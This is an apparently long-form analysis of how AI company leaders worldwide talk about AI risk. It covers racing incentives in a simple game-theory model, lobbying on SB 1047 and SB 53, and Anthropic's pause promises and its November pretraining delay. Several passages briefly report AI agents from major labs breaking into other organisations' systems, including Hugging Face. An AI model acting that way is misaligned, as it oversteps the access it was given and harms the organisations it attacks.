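At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025, Wu said that AGI was already becoming a reality, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said there the same day that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. This was DeepSeek's first public appearance in almost a year, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025).

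Chen was talking about jobs. He thought AI could start to replace some of them within 5 to 10 years and take over most human work within 10 to 20, at which point technology companies would have to become "defenders", according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*. DigiTimes' *As AI advances, DeepSeek calls for moral accountability* reported that he also wanted companies to say openly which professions were likely to disappear. He remained "extremely positive about the technology" itself, according to Business Today's *DeepSeek returns after year-long silence, researcher warns of AI’s threat* (2025). The headline on Reuters' *Future Bright for AI, Dark for Humanity* (2025) describes him as a senior executive, and someone who read only the headline might think that DeepSeek's management had warned of human extinction. The speech shows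 that someone at DeepSeek could criticise AI's effects at a government-organised event, but it is weak evidence of what Liang thinks.

In July 2026, Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who co-founded Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), made the fullest statement on safety by a founder of a Chinese AI company. He wrote it as an internal letter but addressed it to both his staff and outsiders who care about AI's future, and several news outlets had it within a day. 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026) printed the full text.

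Tang announced that Zhipu would spend the next two years on four things: AI that can carry out tasks lasting months or years, large groups of agents that work without people, models that train themselves, and safety, which he said he most wanted to stress. He promised resources on the scale of 10 billion (presumably yuan) for research into how models reach their decisions. He said human ethics and national law would be built into a model's values from the start instead of added later as patches. He cited a leading foreign model whose developer had held back its full release, and concluded that work on aligning superintelligence must advance in step with work on building it.

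That principle is close to what Amodei and OpenAI asked for later in the year, but Tang gave no threshold and named nobody who could hold Zhipu to it. He also wanted models to rewrite their own code inside a secure environment, so that the speed of human engineers would no longer limit their progress. Tang does not say in the letter whether Zhipu would delay that work if the safety research fell behind.

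Huxiu's *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax* (2026) offers a commercial explanation for the letter. Shares in MiniMax, a Chinese rival, had collapsed days earlier after early investors became free to sell, and the market began to value the company like an ordinary software business. Zhipu's market value had fallen from HK$1 trillion to HK$730 billion. Huxiu notes that Tang barely mentioned coding tools, the source of Zhipu's recent growth, and argues that he wanted investors to see Zhipu as an AGI company before they labeled it a coding company.

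This explains the talk of AGI better than the talk of safety, since Tang could have promised AGI without spending heavily on studying how models work internally. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had similarly invoked AGI when he pledged to take no salary until his company achieved it, according to Jiang (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*. How much salary Yan gives up depends on what he counts as AGI, and a founder's wealth is mostly in shares anyway.

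Tang may also have become less worried, or more selective about what worries him. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* (2026), an article about Zhipu's plans to raise $5 billion that autumn, quotes him as saying that until a model reaches true AGI, discussions of safety may still concern low-level problems. This second-hand remark is consistent with the letter if he thinks the serious dangers begin at AGI, but it gives Zhipu a reason to postpone dealing with them.

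### What Chinese companies have signed, and what they can say

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the level of severe risk they would find intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish their plans by the Paris summit in February 2025, but Zhipu missed that deadline.

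In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by the country's AI Industry Alliance. Their promises included setting up safety teams, testing their models for dangerous behaviour and protecting their data. These commitments covered far more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul ones, but they were easier to keep because they set no danger level at which a company would have to stop.

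Chinese executives also speak under a government that can harm them much more than the US government usually harms American executives. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, the authorities halted the record share sale of Ant, the payments company he controlled. The government can also raise an executive's status, as it did in January 2025 when it invited Liang to comment on its policies alongside academics, officials and the heads of state-owned conglomerates.

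The danger itself can be discussed in China. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. In September 2026 they published the third version of a national AI safety framework, which added a category for the risks of agents. The framework has no legal force, but regulators use it when they review AI services, according to OhmyNews. The OhmyNews article says that Chinese companies push development forward while the state restrains it, whereas American companies have been left to propose restraints themselves. Under that division of roles, a Chinese executive who called for a slowdown would be telling the state how to do its job.

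Even Tang's defence of open models may have been aimed partly at Beijing. He wrote that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few people, and that a few rules should not be able to take it back at any time. American restrictions were the obvious target, since Anthropic bans Chinese developers from using its products. But according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, Reuters had just reported that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. In the same letter, Tang wrote that AI must serve national strategy.

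### Chinese replies to the call for a slower pace

Most of the prominent Chinese replies to Amodei's September essay came from officials and state newspapers. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation served no one's interest. The next day the ministry added that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*.

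Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused American executives of trying to turn a temporary lead into permanent rules. It noted that the essay appeared the day after news of Anthropic's plans for a huge share sale, and that the company was still buying computing power worth tens of billions of dollars. That complaint was reasonable in September, but Anthropic's November delay has weakened it. Another Global Times article, Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who thought that both the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused were trying to contain China. Neither position is strong evidence of that motive if the opposite position also counts as evidence of it.

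The complaint about containment had a basis in the essay. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers, and wrote that such measures could significantly widen the American lead within three to five years. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lianhe Zaobao that some of these measures could be justified on security grounds, but that they would become competition policy if they were judged by whether they slowed China down. A Chinese company head would have little reason to endorse a plan under which his company paused and its rivals pulled further ahead. China Daily, another state newspaper, wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global," but it welcomed the planned safety talks between the two governments.

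The companies responded mainly by releasing products. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month that autumn. It also cites a DeepSeek engineer who rejected pacing because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models but was not speaking as a company leader.

The "Chinese leaders" in Kanchwala's newspaper story *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, published after the November essays, were scientists and policy advisers at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs a research laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

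Gao and Gong were closer to Amodei on the details. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong called for mandatory incident reports, which are also part of Amodei's first principle.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind and co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023. He told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. He was more concerned that American models would shape how Europeans understand the world. This cultural argument also gives Europeans a reason to buy from Mistral.

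The religious comparison explains why some people find AGI attractive or frightening, but it is not evidence about whether a machine could escape control. Agents broke into Hugging Face regardless of whether anyone believed in AGI. Mensch made a more substantial argument about regulation in November 2023, as the European Union was finishing its AI Act. He compared a general model to a programming language. He argued that nobody would ban the language C because criminals can write malicious software in it, so the law should regulate what people build with a model rather than the model itself.

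That comparison worked better in 2023 than it does now, because some models in 2026 can find security holes by themselves, which a programming language like C cannot do. It also suited a young company that gave models away and could not easily monitor what people did with them. France, Germany and Italy took a similar position in the negotiations. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the German company Aleph Alpha, also opposed binding rules for general models, but his company soon had less at stake. In 2024 he said a European language model was no longer enough to sustain a business, and Aleph Alpha turned to helping organisations use AI.

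The final Act did regulate general models, with heavier duties for the most powerful and some exemptions for open ones. Two months after negotiators agreed on the law, Microsoft announced an investment in Mistral. This annoyed some legislators, because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's alternative to American technology. In July 2025 Mensch joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to important parts of the Act. Days later Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code for general models, which covers severe risks including loss of control, a danger Mensch plays down.

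Aidan Gomez's Canadian company, Cohere, also signed the Seoul commitments, the year after he complained about the attention paid to doomsday scenarios. Gomez knows the technology well, having co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But Cohere sells AI to businesses, which want reliable software and have little interest in debating catastrophic risk.

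### Japan, South Korea and India

Masayoshi Son runs SoftBank, a Japanese investment group and one of OpenAI's largest backers. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI could be 10,000 times as intelligent as people within about ten years, and that he had been born to make this happen. He has compared the gap to the one between people and goldfish in order to persuade Japanese businesses to embrace AI, whereas Altman used the Labrador comparison to describe a future he wants to avoid.

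Lee Hae-jin, the founder of the South Korean internet company Naver, warned at the Seoul summit about a world dominated by a few AI models. He thought those models' answers would come to shape how people understand their own history and culture. Naver, like Mistral, sells a local alternative to such models.

In India, Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of spreading panic about safety. He said they "can slow down themselves", a remark NDTV Profit used in a headline. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun to slow down on at least one training run.

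### Why they differ from the Americans

Distance from the frontier is part of the answer. A company that follows others can expect them to meet any new danger first. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported in November 2026 that Zhipu's next flagship model was late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation. Its rival Moonshot expected the time between its major model releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to foreign computing power. Such companies worry more about falling behind than about going too fast. But Zhipu was also behind in July, and Tang still stressed safety above his other plans.

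Some leaders also depend on open models, so calling such models dangerous would mean criticising their own products. This fits Mensch, and it fits Tang's claim that real security comes from sharing and public scrutiny. There is already a reported case of misuse, in which a hacker used DeepSeek and Kimi models in attacks on as many as 100 organisations, though he also used an older version of Claude. Dependence on open models cannot explain why Robin Li was among the least worried leaders, because in 2024 Baidu kept its best models closed and Li argued that closed models would stay ahead.

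Government pressure best explains why the heads of Chinese companies don't talk about slowing down AI. They can discuss risks that officials already recognise, but they would gain nothing at home by supporting an American plan to limit Chinese AI. Government pressure does not explain why Gomez disagrees with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction. Both live in Canada, where the government has paid for safety research, so Gomez could have agreed with them at no political risk.

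He and Mensch may sincerely disagree with the Americans. Both have technical training, and both said much the same thing before and after their companies became valuable. That explanation fits Liang less well. If the transcript is genuine, he agrees with Amodei that AI will speed up its own development, and he sees no limit to how capable it can become, but he does not say why that should be safe.

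## Why they build what they warn about, and whether they keep their promises

Amodei and Altman, unlike Liang, have spent years explaining why people who fear advanced AI should be the ones to build it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever any one company does.
2. It is better for careful developers to be at the front than careless ones.
3. A company at the front can study the most capable models and influence its rivals and governments.
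4. Stopping would be wrong, because it would deny people great benefits and let worse rivals get ahead, above all authoritarian states.

Altman relied on the first two premises in 2015, when he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. Hassabis also wanted careful people in the lead, but he hoped to gather them in a single team, so each new rival was a setback for him. Huang hardly needs the first three, because he doesn't think the work is very dangerous. Amodei holds all four, and the third includes his "race to the top".

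In "Planning for AGI and beyond" (2023), OpenAI added that many people at the company thought it safest for AGI to arrive early and then improve slowly. The argument was that if researchers waited, chips would accumulate, and whoever finally found the right method could immediately run it on an enormous stock of them. AI's abilities might then jump almost overnight. Starting early, while chips were scarce, would force progress into smaller steps and give people time to adapt.

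That argument is coherent, but it is hard to reconcile with Stargate, the data-centre project that Altman announced two years later. A company that fears a sudden jump in AI abilities has a reason not to help build the largest stock of chips in history. Altman could reply that if the chips are in constant use, no idle stock builds up, so abilities still grow steadily. But a better method would also spread quickly across chips already in use, and by 2025 he was writing that AI had begun to speed up the search for better methods.

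### Whether joining the race speeds it up

OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared Google's control of DeepMind. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build AI in their own way, and Musk later started xAI to compete with OpenAI. Each new company could truthfully say that others would build AI anyway, and its own work on AI strengthened that argument for the next company.

Founders who say powerful AI was coming anyway could mean that it would have come eventually or that it would have come just as soon. The first claim is very plausible, since Google's researchers invented the transformer and Google had its own language models. The second is doubtful, because Google was in no hurry to offer those models to the public until OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google then announced a rival chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. The founders need the second claim to say that joining the race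 did no harm.

Anthropic can point out that it had a version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the public race by about half a year at most. But Anthropic has since become a leader, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says the company has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes.

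In September 2026, Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. If competition between the laboratories has brought that moment forward by a year, it has already used up much of the time he now wants to gain. He argues in his defence that a year mattered less in 2023 than it does now. Yet competition continued after he asked for a slowdown. Within a week of his September essay, three sources said that Anthropic might release a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after GPT-6 Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

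Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), thinks Anthropic should stay in the race anyway. Suppose its leaders believe there is about an 80 per cent chance that things would go well if Anthropic built the most advanced AI, but only a 60 per cent chance if someone else did. By their own estimate, stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely.

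The size of the advantage depends on how likely Anthropic is to get there first. If its chance is one in three, the overall odds of a good outcome are:

*(1/3 × 80%) + (2/3 × 60%) = 67%*

If Anthropic dropped out, the odds would fall to 60 per cent. But that assumes its rivals would be no more careful without competition from Anthropic. If they slowed down enough to raise the odds from 60 to 67 per cent, Anthropic would gain nothing by staying. If Anthropic's example makes its rivals more careful, the case for staying is stronger than Dearnaley's numbers suggest. Nobody knows these odds to within 7 points, so the calculation can't settle whether Anthropic should stay, but it does show that a small effect on rivals would be enough to reverse the answer.

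It also assumes that Anthropic is the careful one. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. The companies differed more in how they disclosed the incidents. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on its website that Claude had hacked three organisations, while Google disclosed three cases after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. But Anthropic also told Congress that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", in a letter it later walked back. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI included the letter in a list of complaints about the company, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

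Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. In posts reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He also insisted that the fear inside the companies is "not a marketing stunt", and that many executives phrase things more mildly in the press to sound sensible. His account supports the leaders' sincerity but undermines their second premise, because he describes people at the leading companies as frightened but still not careful enough.

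### Why two companies that want to slow down may both race

Suppose, for example, that companies A and B share a market worth 10. If both go at the same speed, each earns 5. If one races while the other goes slowly, the racer earns 9 and the other 1. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely, which costs both companies 2 on average.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −1, B gets 7 |
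| **A races** | A gets 7, B gets −1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would much rather go slowly together than race together. But if B goes slowly, A gets 7 instead of 5 by racing, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of −1 by racing. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1.

Racing brings a company 4 more in sales and costs it 2 in added risk. Both companies will race as long as that cost is below 4 for each of them. Above 4, each would slow down even if the other did not. A company counts only the part of a disaster that falls on itself, so both companies can find racing worthwhile even when it is terrible for everybody else.

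Extinction is different, because it would also kill the chief executives. A chief executive who races anyway must believe that his own racing adds little to the danger, or that a rival's victory would be worse. Amodei makes the second argument about authoritarian states.

Now suppose that A and B agree to go slowly, and that each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheat who escapes notice gets 7. One who is caught early ends up in a race and gets 1. If inspectors catch cheats with probability *q*, a cheat can expect:

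*7 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 7 − 6q*

Keeping the agreement is worth 5, so cheating is the better choice only if *q* is below one in three. If a regulator also fined cheaters 2, *q* would have to be below one in four. Fairly poor inspectors can therefore be enough to sustain an agreement. Without inspectors, A has little reason to slow down, even if B honestly announces that it has done so.

Real companies have more than two rivals, some of them in China, and they can change speed from month to month. A company with a comfortable lead can also slow down for a few weeks without being overtaken. Still, the example shows why Amodei wants evaluators inside every frontier company, and why the limits he proposed in his September essay depended, as Umoh noted, on the whole industry rather than on Anthropic alone.

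### The race to the top

Amodei thinks companies can also compete to be safe. He says thousands of candidates have gone through Anthropic's recruitment, many of them attracted by some responsible practice. When one of these candidates accepts a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few of these conversations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

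Rivals have made similar safety commitments after Anthropic did. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy on what safeguards a model would need at each level of danger, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies within a year. In 2026, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators within days. Governments were also asking for such policies, so neither case proves that Anthropic's example was the cause, but the sequence is what Amodei's theory predicts.

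When the companies copy a safety practice, they can do less than they announce. Thezvi writes that neither company has given its evaluators quite the employee-like access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also suspects that some recruits name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much candidates care about it.

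Companies can also follow each other in lowering safety standards. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

The theory does not clearly require Anthropic to be first. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. After the White House accord in September, Anthropic had taken a harder line, saying that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei has since accepted that the company could have handled this better. If a close second has most of the influence and speeds up the field less, it may do more good than the leader. Nobody has measured either effect, and the leader also earns more.

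### What they asked lawmakers for

A company that wants its rivals held to high standards can ask for a law. Altman supported AI licences in the Senate in May 2023. About a week later, he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days. Both the threat and OpenAI's earlier lobbying over which models counted as high-risk are consistent with his support for licences if he wanted strict rules only for much more powerful models.

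A better test came in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill, reasonably arguing that the federal government should set such rules. But in 2025 it asked the federal government for a voluntary arrangement and protection from state laws.

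Anthropic asked for changes to SB 1047 that would weaken enforcement before any harm occurred, and legislators accepted several of them. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, which fell short of an endorsement. Musk supported the bill, though it would have covered xAI. The governor vetoed it.

California's next attempt, SB 53, mainly required companies to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in 2025. Amodei says the company took a political risk by doing so and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. OpenAI did not endorse it, and asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had accepted certain federal or European arrangements.

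Anthropic's conduct was less impressive after SB 53 passed. The law lets the state penalise a company that breaks its own published safety framework. Calvin complains, in the list that Mowshowitz reprints, that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding commitments about models it uses internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. The separate framework also suggests that Anthropic promises less when it can be fined for breaking its promises.

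The sharpest contrast between Anthropic's essays and its lobbying came in October 2026, when Politico reported that the company had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, the draft would have allowed only the Commerce Department to seek a halt to a model, and the department would have had to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which critics said included parts of SB 53.

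In June Amodei had called for a government that could block a dangerous model before release. A regulator that has to wait until a disaster is imminent, and then win in court, has much less power. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put Anthropic's existing ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He said Anthropic had always wanted any override of state law to be narrow, and would revise that part. He also pointed out that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill that leaves the states free to regulate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that circulating a bill amounts to asking for what is in it, and that Anthropic was apparently content with a weak one.

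Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a floor for the states. He may have really changed his mind in response to criticism, as public scrutiny is supposed to make people do. Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants, because the company wrote it for legislative staff, not the public. The next bill Anthropic circulates will be better evidence than either document.

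### Promises to stop

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if a model's abilities outran its safeguards. With narrow exceptions, the promise applied even if rivals carried on. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In the two-company example, the old promise was valuable as evidence of sincerity because it committed Anthropic to going slowly while a rival raced, the worst position in the table. The new policy commits the company to slowing down only when doing so would put it at little disadvantage. Amodei also defends the change as a matter of flexibility, and a company can hardly be blamed for avoiding a payoff of −1. But the promise had earned Anthropic credit with recruits and regulators for more than two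 years before the company withdrew it. OpenAI's offer to step aside for a rival and its pledge of computing power for alignment were also easiest to make years before the company would have to act on them.

Amodei still promises that Anthropic will stop if he comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. Stopping would be very expensive. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter. After six months without a release, the company would have no models that new to sell. It would also still owe most of its bill for computing power, which it has agreed to pay regardless and which Yeni Safak puts at $417 billion or more. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while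 acknowledging that safety might not keep up.

However, shareholders could not easily prevent Anthropic from stopping. The founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters, according to thezvi. If they lose confidence in safety and Anthropic carries on, they will not be able to blame other shareholders for outvoting them.

OpenAI made no comparable promise in advance, but in 2026 it stopped work several times. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. The September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra followed. These stops held back a finished product as well as research, so OpenAI probably gave up more by stopping than by signing any statement. But they followed incidents that were already public or would have been very damaging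 if revealed later, so OpenAI had reasons to stop even if it cared only about its reputation. It also released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the day after news broke that it had shelved Astra.

### The November delay

By the time Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, Anthropic had lost the trust of many people who worried about AI. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, and that a coalition had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. In 2023 the coalition's organiser, the Center for AI Safety, had published the extinction statement that Amodei signed.

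Some readers suspected that the delay was safety-washing, which means presenting a company as safer, or more concerned with safety, than its conduct shows. The word comes from "greenwashing", the same practice with environmental claims. An imperfect or profitable safety measure isn't safety-washing if it does what the company says. To support the charge, a critic would need to show that the measure changed little, for example because Anthropic had already planned the same schedule, that the company quietly reversed it once attention had moved on, or that the company lobbied privately against rules it praised in public.

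A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, described how the first of these might have happened. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training, so the gap before the next pretraining run would be part of the normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick.

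Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It makes the same complaint about Anthropic's 14-day wait, since the company itself decides what counts as safety work, which is exempt.

The objection correctly describes what outsiders have seen so far, but it understates what they could check. Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and researchers from METR spent 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing staff. People with that access could compare the dated training plan with records of how the company used its chips in November and December. None of them has publicly confirmed the delay. Such access also has limits. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted from METR's report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

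Anthropic also appears to have disclosed the delay earlier. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month, as NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported at the time. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay, and the lengths and dates fit. If so, Anthropic decided on the delay before its shares were listed, and described it to investors as a risk before presenting it to the public as an example.

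The prospectus makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in one can lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches itself accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the prospectus also raises a question about the motive. It explained the delay as protection against theft of the model and intellectual property, while Amodei also mentioned alignment. Preventing theft protects the public from misuse, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset, so a company that cared only about its property might have made much the same decision.

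The staff transfers, which include several leaders of the teams that make Anthropic's models more capable, are harder to explain that way. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before using major advances in its algorithms in training, the company was also checking whether they were safe and whether people could still monitor the resulting models. An insincere company could announce such transfers, but making them would mean giving up scarce engineers, and more than 100 people would know if the transfers were not real.

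Anthropic had also delayed the release of finished models. It had its first Mythos models in February but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready and it released the models generally. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in a long October post that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By then, the company itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security holes.

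The Mythos delay is better evidence than the November one. It lasted longer, and it applied to products that customers would have paid for immediately, so Archimedes's doubt about the training cycle doesn't apply. The delay may still have had commercial benefits. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, thought the stance could pay off in the long run for a company preparing to sell shares. Withholding a model as too dangerous to release is memorable advertising, but four months of lost sales is a lot of money to give up for it.

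In his October post, Amodei answered Calvin's nine-item list, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. He cited nine decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including the Mythos delay, the company's refusal to sell to companies controlled from China, and biological safeguards so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. He described the chips and computing deals as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace.

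These are ordinary business decisions, but a race consists largely of such decisions. Calvin's list and Amodei's can both be accurate. Anthropic has made real sacrifices to make individual models safer, but rarely one large enough to threaten its place at the front of the race.

The November delay fits that pattern. Dearnaley suspects that by then, a delay lost Anthropic less ground to its rivals, because Anthropic and OpenAI had made it harder for Chinese companies to train on their models' answers, and safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about the same amount. Anthropic had also released its main products on time, with new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

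Tech Trenches, though hostile to Anthropic, gives another reason not to read much into the rise in the company's shares on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work falls short by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. An extension would be stronger evidence than the first six weeks of delay, especially if OpenAI were training at full speed again.

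## Does frank talk by company leaders help or harm safety?

Whether a warning helps or harms safety doesn't depend only on whether the speaker means it. A chief executive who doesn't believe his own warning might still persuade a government to test dangerous models, and one who is frightened might inspire somebody to start a rival company. Most of the evidence concerns AI warnings from any source, so it applies only indirectly to company leaders.

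### What warnings can achieve

Company heads see test results and near misses that outsiders don't, and they use new models months before the public does. The Substack writer saanyaojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, sees Amodei as a man unusually close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Critics often suspect him of stoking fear to slow his competitors.

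This closeness makes leaders good sources on what their own models can do. It helps them much less in judging whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, because nobody has observed a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the risks so differently that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

Warnings from company heads can also make concern about catastrophic risk respectable. In March 2023 a reporter at a White House briefing quoted the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped. People in the room laughed. Two months later, after Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the statement on extinction, the press secretary answered a similar question seriously. The change can't be attributed to the company heads alone, because Hinton and Bengio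 had also signed.

A warning from the industry makes it easier for a government to act. A minister who wants to restrict a product usually has to overcome manufacturers who say it is safe, as the tobacco companies did. If the manufacturers themselves call the product dangerous, they can no longer make that argument.

### Warnings as advertising

In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He meant mainly academics and journalists who accept a company's boasts about its technology and turn them into dire warnings, which spreads the boasts further. An executive can deliberately create the same effect by warning about his own product.

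Anthropic's share sale shows that such warnings don't scare investors away. The prospectus mentioned existential risk, yet the offering was the largest on record, and more than half of the institutions that bid received no shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 21% after $107.3 billion IPO breaks record*. But the sale doesn't show that the warnings attracted anyone, because Anthropic's extremely fast revenue growth was reason enough to want the shares. Alarming the public also isn't a standard sales technique, since executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have typically played risks down, as Swoboda and colleagues note.

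Tech Trenches offers the timing of the warnings as evidence. By its count, every Anthropic warning in 2026 came close to a product launch or a financing event. For example, the September essay appeared ten days before Claude Opus 5.5, and the November essay appeared eleven days after the listing. The blog admits it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

The pattern would probably appear even if Amodei chose his dates at random. Between 22 September and 19 November, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, published its prospectus, released new versions of Fable and Mythos, and listed its shares. If events like these happen every three weeks, no date is more than eleven days from the nearest one.

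Warnings may also make a model more attractive to people who would steal it. Tech Trenches says that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced that the model was too dangerous for the public. The group might have tried anyway, but anyone who read the announcement could infer that the model was worth stealing.

### Rivals, rules and false alarms

The best evidence that warnings can draw in rivals comes from the companies' own history. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky wanted people to fear AGI, but some of them decided to build it first. Altman may have been teasing him, but fear of Google's lead did help motivate OpenAI's founders. By 2026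 the effect was probably weaker, because anyone with the money to compete already knew what was at stake.

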